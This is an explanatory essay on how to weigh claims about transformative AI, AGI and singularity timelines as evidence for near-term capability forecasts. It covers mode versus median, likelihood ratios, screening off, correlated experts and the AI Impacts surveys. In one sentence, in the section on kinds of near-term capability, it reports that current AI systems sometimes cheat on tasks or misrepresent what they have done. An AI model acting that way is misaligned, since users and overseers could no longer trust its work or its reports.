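# How to weigh claims about transformative AI and singularity timelines as evidence about near-term capabilities

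## What timeline claims say and what counts as near-term capability

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) that reach the public predict when a dramatic event will happen, such as machines outdoing people at every job or self-improving AI setting off a technological singularity. The singularity is a supposed point at which progress becomes too fast to foresee or follow. A forecast that gives a date for such an event, or a probability distribution over dates, is a *timeline claim*. Scientists have made such claims since at least the 1960s, and surveys and mathematical models now produce them regularly. Less conspicuous forecasts cover *near-term capability*, meaning what AI systems can measurably do within about two years of the forecast. An employer deciding whom to hire, or an agency preparing for AI-assisted hacking, needs forecasts of near-term capability but mostly hears timeline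 claims.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 has to estimate what the best model will score on a programming test in the coming year and how many firms will use it. She then reads that a well-known researcher expects superintelligence within three years. It would be odd to ignore this, since the researcher probably knows a good deal about AI, but it is hard to say which of her estimates should change, or by how much. "Superintelligence" and "expects" each have several meanings, and the test score and the number of firms could easily move in different directions.

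### The events that people put dates on

The singularity is the oldest of these events. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Those activities include designing machines, so such a machine could design a better one, starting a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quoted Good's passage and used "singularity" for the moment when technology creates minds greater than human and our models of the future stop working. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the singularity by the speed of change rather than by an ability, as the point when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow.

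Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) that the singularity claims of Kurzweil, Vinge and Good conflict in their strong forms, though people tend to treat them as one idea. Kurzweil's version uses smooth curves to date inventions fairly precisely, decades ahead. In Vinge's version, nobody can predict anything past the arrival of smarter-than-human minds. In Good's version, progress leaves the old curve once machines start designing machines. Extending the trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter minds, therefore contradicts both Vinge and Good.

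Writers differ on how much time will pass between human-level AI and the singularity. Kurzweil expected the hardware and software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and set the singularity at 2045. Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after the first superhuman intelligence. For a near-term forecaster, the earlier event in each account matters more because only it could plausibly affect next year's results, but headlines often leave it out.

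*Transformative AI* is defined by its effect. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to mean AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The word "transformative" doesn't convey this very high threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions consulting firms that were already discussing how AI was beginning to transform business, an effect far smaller than the one Karnofsky described. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser conceded that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

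Because the short definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer one that a system can meet in any of three ways. A system qualifies if it can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Finally, it qualifies if it is itself the driving technology, for instance in surveillance or autonomous weapons. The first two conditions concern ability, which is easier to check than whether a revolution is under way. None of the three requires human-like breadth. A system that only read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might qualify while failing at much of what people do.

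Most other milestones are defined by what AI can do. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work, but definitions vary enough that an AGI date means little without the definition behind it. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus runs a much-cited AGI question with four conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the question as too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, and too lax because it leaves out long independent projects and new scientific insight. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote office jobs, while one that could do those jobs might fail because it lacked the robotic abilities.

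The researcher's prediction uses the word *superintelligence*, which usually means an intellect far above the human level in nearly every domain. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines it as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed AI researchers about two further milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* exists when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The researchers' even-odds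 date for full automation was some seventy years later than their date for HLMI, even though a job is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two should therefore arrive at about the same time. Karnofsky, discussing an earlier survey, used HLMI for a system that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. HLMI dates from different surveys may therefore not refer to the same event.

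The narrowest milestone, and the closest to present systems, is the *automated coder*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, defines this ability as the point at which the leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than AI help with coding. That could happen long before any AI could do a nurse's job.

Even with the wording fixed, a date can refer to different stages. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is used in ordinary products and workflows, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity,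 sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades later. The delay may be shorter for software, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

### A year, a median or a distribution

Timeline claims also differ in form. Good gave a probability and a deadline, thinking it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. Vinge gave a window, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Karnofsky gave a minimum probability of 10% for transformative AI within twenty years, and Kurzweil named a single year.

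A single year is the hardest form of timeline claim to use, because it could be either the forecaster's *most likely year* or their *median*. The most likely year, or mode, is the year with the highest individual probability. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. Both summarize a full probability distribution, and for AI milestones they are often years apart. The invented distribution below, for a milestone as seen from the end of 2026, has a fairly typical shape.

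| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% |
| 2029 | 10% | 28% |
| 2030 | 8% | 36% |
| 2031 | 6% | 42% |
| 2032 | 5% | 47% |
| 2033 | 4% | 51% |
| 2034–2040 | 19% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2060 or never | 15% | 100% |

A forecaster could truthfully name 2028 as the most likely year for a milestone while putting the median in 2033 and giving an 82% chance that the milestone will come after 2028 or not at all. The most likely year is earlier than the median because the milestone cannot happen in the past but can be delayed almost without limit, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and spread thinly over later decades. Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027,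 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median can make a revision look larger than it is. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, which was the group's most likely year, though their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When the group released new estimates, several newspapers reported that its forecasts had moved much later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that these articles had compared the old most likely year with new medians, or with the output of a model run with another author's settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but that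 change of about two and a half years is smaller than the mixed comparison suggests.

Even the median can mislead a forecaster working on the next two years, because it does not show how much probability falls in that period. Two people can both have a median of 2033, but one may give an 18% chance that the milestone will come by the end of 2028, while the other is nearly certain it will come between 2030 and 2036 and so gives almost no chance by the end of 2028.

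Many claims are also conditional. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about HLMI on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without being slowed by governments, for example. To turn such a date into a prediction about the actual world, the reader has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold.

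### Four kinds of near-term capability

"What AI can do next year", like "when AGI arrives", can refer to several different quantities. *Benchmark scores* are results on fixed sets of test questions or tasks. *Task length* is how big a job an AI can finish, measured by how long the job takes a skilled human. Researchers usually report it as a time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds at a stated rate. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate from the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, has a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success. *Reliability* is how consistently a system does what its user asked. It needs separate attention because an AI with a five-hour horizon at 50% success fails about half of the five-hour tasks in the test. *Practical use* is what happens when people use the system for work, including how much of the work it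 takes over, how much faster they work, and what they pay for it.

These kinds of capability differ widely in late 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Current systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, which a measure of task length may not detect.

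Practical use is uneven, and AI can write most of a company's code without doing most of its research and development work. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of approved code at the AI company Anthropic by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was lower but rose quickly, from 1% in March to 26% in August.

Measurements of speed differ even more. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compares a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 with an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 that averaged 4. METR suspects that its own figure is too low because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to take part, while employees of an AI company may well overrate their tools. Kokotajlo's median estimate is 2, and he guesses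 that an automated coder would correspond to about 20. A forecaster who predicts "progress in AI coding" has to decide which of these numbers she means, because she could be right about one and badly wrong about another.

### From the claim to next year, and back

The forecaster in the opening case wants to reason from the claim to near-term capability. If superintelligence is to exist by the end of 2029, some things probably have to happen first. In the AI Futures Project's model, an automated coder comes first, then AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, and then superintelligence. Under that model, a three-year claim implies that in 2027 coding uplift should grow fast and AI should take over longer pieces of research. It implies much less about how many firms will use AI, because one company could build all of this internally while other businesses lag behind. A claim that the singularity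 will come in 2045 is compatible with almost any result in 2027.

However, she has learned only that a researcher believes superintelligence is coming. The belief may rest on unreleased systems that she knows nothing about, or on public charts that she has already studied. Published dates also change for reasons that have little to do with new results. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, and attributed more of the change to better modelling of AI research than to new empirical evidence. Most of the delay is therefore not evidence that progress in the laboratories slowed.

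Forecasters also reason in the other direction, using near-term results to revise their timeline claims. In 2021, Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2060. He moved it to about 2050 in July 2022, after AI systems did far better than he had predicted on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The group has since made such checks regularly. In August 2026 it compared the world with the quantities in its AI 2027 scenario, concluded that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, and factored that into its new dates.

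The kind of result matters as much as its size. Slow adoption by businesses is a reason to doubt a claim about economic transformation in the next few years, but it is much weaker evidence against an early date for HLMI, whose definition sets adoption aside. Roughly the reverse is true of a jump in benchmark scores with no change in anyone's productivity, which is more relevant to the HLMI date than to the economic claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, covers inference in both directions. To use it, the forecaster needs to know how much more probable a given result in 2027 would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and a headline about superintelligence in three years does not include that number.

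## How much a distant forecast should change a near-term one

### What an announcement is worth

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will pass a certain threshold on a hard programming benchmark in 2027. Then the head of an AI company announces that AGI is imminent. How far her 30% should move depends on how much more probable the announcement is if AI is going to pass the threshold than if it isn't. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

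posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it.

Company leaders have reasons to sound optimistic whatever their laboratories find. Suppose this one would make the announcement with 80% probability if progress is fast enough for AI to pass the threshold, and with 60% probability if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, which raises the forecaster's odds from 0.43 to 0.57, a probability of about 36%. Suppose instead that the announcement comes from an independent analyst with less to gain, who would make it with 50% probability if progress is fast enough and 20% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, and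 the forecaster's estimate rises to about 52%.

Counting cases gives the same answers. AI passes the threshold in 30 of 100 possible versions of 2027. The company leader makes the announcement in 24 of those 30 and in 42 of the other 70, so AI passes in 24 of the 66 versions where the leader makes it. The analyst makes it in 15 of the 30 and 14 of the 70, so AI passes in 15 of those 29. The analyst makes the announcement less often than the leader even when progress is fast. But it is stronger evidence coming from the analyst, who rarely makes it when progress is slow.

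In the same count, the leader says nothing in 6 of the 30 fast versions and 28 of the 70 slow ones, so the leader's silence should lower the estimate from 30% to about 18%. This twelve-point drop is larger than the six-point rise when the leader speaks, because silence is less common. For the same reason, if somebody announces AGI every year, a year without an announcement is more informative than a year with one.

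The forecaster has to guess these likelihoods, perhaps from what the same person said in earlier years that turned out to be slow. Small errors in the guesses don't change the result much when the ratio is near 1. If the leader would make the announcement in 70% of slow years rather than 60%, the estimate is 33% instead of 36%.

Averaging one's own probability with another person's can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a benchmark result a 30% chance and a colleague gives it 25%. Averaging would lower her estimate. But if the colleague started at 10% and went up to 25% after seeing a private test result, the colleague's odds tripled. If the forecaster trusts the colleague's reading of that result and has seen nothing like it herself, she should triple her own odds, which takes her from 30% to 56%. She therefore needs to know how far the evidence moved the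 colleague, which she can't tell from a probability or date alone.

### From an arrival date to next year's results

So far the forecaster has treated the announcement as direct evidence about the benchmark. But a timeline claim gives a date for AGI, and she has to get from there to 2027. Call the arrival date T and the near-term result C. Writing P(C | T) for the probability of C given T, ordinary probability theory says that

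P(C | claim) = sum over T of P(C | T and claim) × P(T | claim)

If the claim bears on C only through T, then it has nothing more to add once T is fixed. P(C | T and claim) is then the same as P(C | T), and the formula becomes

P(C | claim) = sum over T of P(C | T) × P(T | claim)

For each possible arrival date, the forecaster now needs to estimate how probable the result would be if that date were correct, and how probable the date itself is given the claim.

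For an easier benchmark, she thinks AI has an 80% chance of passing in 2027 if AGI arrives by 2030, 60% if AGI arrives between 2031 and 2045, and 50% if it arrives later or never. She starts with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% for the three periods, so her chance of a pass is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.60. Because of a timeline claim, she then changes those probabilities to 50%, 30% and 20%, and her chance of a pass becomes 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.68. She has more than doubled her probability that AGI will come within about three years, but her forecast for the benchmark has risen by only eight percentage points. Even if she were certain that AGI would arrive by 2030, her forecast would rise only to 80%.

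The effect is small because scores on this benchmark will probably rise whether AGI is three years away or thirty. The arrival date matters more for some near-term quantities and less for others. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the same change of mind about AGI would affect forecasts of three results.

| Result in 2027 | If AGI by 2030 | If AGI 2031–2045 | If later or never | Before the claim | After the claim |
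|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the easier benchmark | 80% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 68% |
| Coding uplift doubles at a leading AI company | 90% | 50% | 20% | 46% | 64% |
| Business use of AI grows by half | 50% | 40% | 40% | 42% | 45% |

Coding uplift moves most because AGI by 2030 probably requires AI to speed up AI research first, while business use can lag behind.

The example also assumed a very persuasive claim. Raising the probability of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 50% multiplies the forecaster's odds by four, so she must think the claimant is four times as likely to make the claim if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. The company leader's likelihood ratio was 1.33. If the same ratio applies to the arrival date, the announcement raises her forecast for AGI by 2030 from 20% to 25%, and her forecast for the easier benchmark from 60% to 61%.

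A forecaster can also use the same numbers in reverse, to update her belief in AGI by 2030 after seeing a result in 2027. If she starts at 20%, she should move to 27% if AI passes the easier benchmark and to 10% if it fails. She should move to 39% if coding uplift doubles and to less than 4% if it doesn't. The more strongly a result depends on when AGI arrives, the better it tests a claim about the arrival date, so a forecaster who has time to follow only one of these quantities should follow coding uplift, even though it is hard to measure.

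### Two people who agree about the scores

The simpler formula requires that the claim be evidence about near-term results only because it is evidence about the arrival date. This condition often fails in AI, because people who give very different dates may expect similar benchmark scores.

In April 2025, Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. Around the same time, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of about 2031 for AGI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, says the crucial disagreement is over how much benchmark progress indicates about progress towards high-level machine intelligence, rather than how fast benchmark progress will be.

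Lifland first estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research problems, and then how long it would take to close the gaps between those fairly tidy problems and real research. Real projects take longer, involve far more code and give slower feedback, and the AI would also have to be cheap and fast enough. He thought AI could plausibly close these gaps within a few years, but he was very uncertain about this step, which he considered the most important part of the argument.

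Erdil objects that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, so we can't tell from a rising score how much progress is still needed. He instead compares the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia with the wages for jobs that people can do from home, which total about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by his estimate, roughly $20 trillion worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept multiplying at its past rate, it would reach the worldwide figure in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow well before then, so his median is 20 years rather than eight. Internet companies slowed in the same way: their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then took more than two decades to double twice more after inflation.

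This kind of dispute can change a forecast of when AGI will arrive without changing the forecast of scores. Suppose AGI will arrive by 2030 if and only if scores rise fast and high scores mean that AI can do most real work. The forecaster gives the first a 60% chance and the second a one-in-three chance, and treats them as independent, so her chance of AGI by 2030 is 20%. Someone with Lifland's view then persuades her that high scores mean more than she had thought, and she raises the second chance to five in six. Her chance of AGI by 2030 rises to 50%, the same jump as before. Her probability that scores will rise fast is still 60%, because she learned nothing new about how fast they will rise.

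If she had used the simpler formula with the values of P(C | T) she held before the conversation, she would have mistakenly raised her probability of fast-rising scores to 75%. The claim changed her mind about the arrival date by changing her view of what benchmarks mean, and that view has no bearing on next year's scores.

Now suppose she talks to someone who has seen test results from an unreleased model. She raises her probability of fast-rising scores from 60% to 90% but doesn't change her view of what those scores mean. Her probability of AGI by 2030 rises only ten points, to 30%. In the other conversation, her AGI forecast changed by thirty points while her benchmark forecast stayed the same. She can't tell from the claimed date alone whether to change her benchmark forecast, so she has to ask why the claimant believes it.

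Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people who predicted AI progress during 2025. Those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, for example on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. This doesn't show whether their predictions were more accurate. The respondents came mostly from the followers and newsletter readers of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so people who reason as Erdil does may have been scarce. Still, the survey is some evidence that a typical early date reflects an expectation that scores will rise faster, as well as a view about what the scores mean.

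Erdil's position does have near-term implications, but for quantities other than benchmark scores. Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned around $10,000 a year for each top-end chip or its equivalent, and that this figure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release even though models had improved greatly. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI automates the economy. He also gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research by 2030 should put that chance much higher. A forecaster who moves from Erdil's view to Lifland's should therefore change her estimates of research speed, and perhaps of revenue per chip, but could keep her benchmark forecasts the same.

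### Evidence the forecaster already has

A claim can be sincere, accurate and still worth nothing to someone who already knows the evidence for it. If a neighbour reports a frost after looking at the thermometer outside, the report is useful to a person still in bed. It is no use to someone who has just read the same thermometer. One piece of evidence *screens off* another when, once the first is known, the second adds nothing. In symbols, with E for the thermometer reading or any other evidence,

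P(C | E and claim) = P(C | E)

Much of the evidence behind AI timelines is public. METR publishes its time horizons, companies publish benchmark scores with each new model, and the AI Futures Project publishes its models with their assumptions. If a researcher bases a prediction of superintelligence within three years on METR's chart, a forecaster who has already studied the chart shouldn't raise her estimates again because of the prediction. This holds even if she hears an expert's opinion before the reasons for it. The reasons are still worth learning, and once she fully understands them, the opinion adds little.

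Few people understand the reasons for a forecast well enough to judge it entirely for themselves. Someone who can't tell whether a model of AI research has sensible parameters, for example, still relies on whoever built it. A good expert has also probably looked for opposing evidence, and is more likely than a poor one to know of it. So a claim can still inform someone who has heard the argument for it, because the claimant may have private information or better judgement.

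Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes the same distinction when he asks how much to defer to an advisor. Someone who defers completely on both counts treats the advisor as an *expert*, which means adopting whatever probability the advisor has. If P′ stands for the advisor's probabilities and H for the hypothesis,

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

This is wrong when the person asking knows something that the advisor doesn't. Elga's example is a weather forecaster who gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should adopt the probability that the forecaster would have if told about the seeding. Elga calls this treating the advisor as a *guru*:

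P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is the listener's extra information. A date for AGI usually needs this correction because it soon goes out of date. If a researcher named 2029 in an interview last January, the question in December is what the researcher would say after seeing the year's new models. Quoting the January date treats the researcher as an expert in Elga's sense, when at best the researcher is a guru.

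Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. Someone who trusts a weather forecaster about snow would still reject a forecast that it will rain eggplants. He argues that people should give equal weight to their own conclusion and that of an advisor they consider equally good at judging the question. Two friends might judge a long series of horse races and, as far as either knows, be equally good at it. If one of them assumed a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagreed, that friend would end up confident of being the better judge without learning who won any of the races. Someone who dismisses early AGI dates on the grounds that only people with poor judgement give them is making much the same mistake, unless there is independent evidence that those people have poor judgement.

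But the circumstances of a disagreement matter. If two people work out their shares of a restaurant bill and one gets $28 and the other $280, the first can reasonably trust the smaller figure, because absurd-looking answers to that kind of question are usually wrong. This is less clear for AI. In 2022, Lifland himself moved his AGI date earlier because results on two benchmarks far exceeded his predictions. A forecast that looks too high to a well-informed person is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a $280 share of the bill for a modest dinner.

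It is easier to tell who has private information than who has good judgement. According to 80,000 Hours, company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI systems. That view is mostly relevant to the coming months. A leader who has watched an unreleased model work through a week-long programming job knows something about next year's products, but probably not much more than outsiders do about how long the remaining obstacles to AGI will take to overcome. So an insider's claim about 2030 could well be more informative about 2027 than about 2030, once the forecaster has allowed for the motives behind it. The forecaster could then use the claim to adjust the near-term forecast directly, without first revising the expected arrival date of AGI.

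### A hundred opinions that count as two

Timeline claims often come in bulk, as a list of researchers who all expect AGI soon. If they had reached their views independently, each name would add a good deal. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. For n equally good opinions whose errors all have the same correlation r with each other, the equivalent number of independent opinions is

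n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If each opinion has an error with variance v, and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n opinions has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. The average of m independent opinions has an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 opinions are equivalent to about nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about two. Because m can never exceed 1/r, a million opinions with a correlation of 0.5 would still be equivalent to only about two.

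The correction greatly changes the result of applying Bayes' rule. The independent analyst had a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which raised the forecaster's probability for the hard benchmark from 30% to 52%. Two such analysts, if independent of each other, would multiply the odds by 2.5 twice and raise the probability to 73%. A hundred independent ones would make it nearly certain. A hundred with a correlation of 0.5 should raise it only to about 73%, and if they are all repeating one person's view, only to 52%. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) similarly finds that when experts state probabilities, many independent experts together give almost perfect information, while any number of identical ones are no better than one.

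It is hard to say how correlated AI forecasters are. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models what makes experts agree and finds that overlap in the information they use is central. In earlier studies that the paper collects, the correlation between experts' judgements averaged 0.60 for *Time* magazine staff who predicted the magazine's annual page sales, and ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Thirteen *Time* employees with a correlation of 0.60 would be worth between one and two independent ones. AI forecasters share at least as much as these groups do. They look at the same few charts, many have similar training, and they read each other's forecasts. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) extends the standard model to this last case, where experts see some of the others' forecasts before giving their own. If an analyst has already averaged in three colleagues'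 dates, a forecaster who combines all four analysts' dates counts those three colleagues' dates twice.

However, these figures measure the correlation between experts' judgements, while the formula needs the correlation between their errors. Good judges agree partly because they are both right, so their judgements can be much more correlated than their errors. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) used expert panels whose answers could be checked, and found only modest dependence between experts in how close their median forecasts came to the truth. If AI forecasters resemble those panels, a hundred of them could be worth considerably more than two. Nobody can measure their errors about the date of AGI until it arrives, but we can measure their errors about next year's benchmark scores within a year. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero. If the whole field leans towards dates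 that are too early or too late, collecting more opinions from it will not correct that bias.

A forecaster who can choose which experts to consult should look for variety. Broomell and Budescu describe a result by Robin Hogarth that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals available. If 100 AI researchers are worth two independent opinions, adding one equally accurate economist whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise the total to about three.

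### The argument for using timeline claims

The case for treating a timeline claim as evidence about next year can be written as four premises and a conclusion.

1. People are more likely to claim that AGI will come early if it really will.
2. The claim gives the forecaster information that she doesn't already have.
3. High near-term capability is more likely if AGI will come early.
4. The claim bears on near-term capability only through the date of AGI.
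5. So the claim should raise her forecast of near-term capability.

One objection to the first premise is that people have predicted human-level machines since the 1960s, when such machines were at least decades away. If early dates appear in every decade, they don't distinguish the decade before AGI from any other. This is a good reason to set the likelihood ratio close to 1, but the premise only requires a ratio above 1. The forecaster can also look for claims that change with the evidence, as Lifland's date did in 2022. Someone who revises like that is probably more likely to give an early date when AGI is near.

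But this defence weakens the second premise. Lifland was reacting to published scores, and a forecaster who had seen those scores learned little from his reaction. The more closely a claim follows public evidence, the more trustworthy it is and the less it adds for anyone who already knows that evidence. A claim can be both trustworthy and informative if it draws on private information or a better method of interpreting public evidence. A newspaper reader who has never heard of time horizons can reasonably revise their forecast a lot after hearing what a careful researcher expects, while a specialist should hardly change theirs.

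The third premise fails if AGI comes from a sudden breakthrough, since the years before it would then look much like years with no breakthrough ahead. This objection is weaker for earlier dates. If AGI is predicted for 2045, the objection seems right, and 2027 could go almost any way. If AGI is predicted by 2029, an uneventful 2027 is much less likely, unless the breakthrough is very abrupt. A forecaster can check this by working backwards from the claim. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", asking what would have to happen through 2027 for the prediction to be likely to come true. Redwood concluded that it would probably not come true. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished the company had included intermediate ones.

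The fourth premise is the weakest. The conclusion doesn't follow without it, because A can be evidence for B, and B evidence for C, without A being evidence for C. In the example about the meaning of benchmarks, the claim made AGI by 2030 more likely, and AGI by 2030 was correlated with fast-rising scores, but the claim had no bearing on scores. The premise can also fail in the opposite direction. An insider's claim may reflect a test result that is directly relevant to next year, and a widely believed claim can attract investment that pays for more computing power, which raises capability whether or not the claim was right.

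A forecaster can avoid most of this by asking the claimant directly about next year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the same panel's views on AGI and on near-term progress in METR's time horizons. For predicting time horizons, the panel's near-term answers are a better starting point than its AGI dates, which probably add little once those answers are known.

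The researcher who expects superintelligence within three years gave no such forecast, so the forecaster has to use the date. Suppose she is generous, accepts the fourth premise, and gives the researcher the independent analyst's likelihood ratio of 2.5 for AGI by 2030. Her probability of AGI by then rises from 20% to 38%. With the invented numbers from the table, her probability rises from 60% to 65% for the easier benchmark, from 46% to 56% for a doubling of coding uplift, and from 42% to 44% for the growth in business use. If she later learns that the researcher relied on charts she had already studied, she should return all of these probabilities to their earlier values.

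## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

People often use surveys to learn what the field thinks, since a single researcher may have unusual views. The longest-running series is from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its most quoted result, from 2023, is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date from many rough answers to differently worded questions, and another equally defensible calculation can give a date that differs by decades.

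### From answers to a date

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. According to its *FAQ* on methods, 2,778 people (15%) took part, and the survey took about 15 minutes. AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short, so 1,714 people estimated when HLMI would arrive and 774 estimated when full automation of labor would.

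Half of the respondents got *fixed-probabilities* questions, which ask how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half got *fixed-years* questions, which for HLMI ask how likely it is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of probability against time. Grace and colleagues then fitted a *gamma distribution* to each person's points. Gamma distributions are a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale in years, and they can stretch far into the future. If someone gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the procedure picks the curve F that minimizes

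(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions about HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes close, giving 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. The last step is to average the curves of all N respondents:

G(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The headline date is the year in which G reaches 50%.

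The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years groups gave quite different forecasts, even though AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% at 40. After curve fitting and averaging, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away (2057) for the fixed-years group. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they give them equal weight, and their 2047 date is a compromise between the two.

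### Combining people who disagree

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the other steps matter. Curve fitting had little effect on the combined dates, which hardly changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly. It did distort some individual answers badly, because a curve with two parameters can't always pass through three points. For example, one respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98%.

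The method of combining people's answers matters much more. Suppose eight of ten researchers put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 2%, and the other two put it at 50%. The mean is 11.6% and the median is 2%. AI Impacts uses the mean, so a minority who give high probabilities for early dates can account for most of the early part of its curve. At later dates, a minority who doubt that HLMI will ever come hold the mean down. The mean therefore tends to reach 10% or 20% earlier than the median does, and 80% later.

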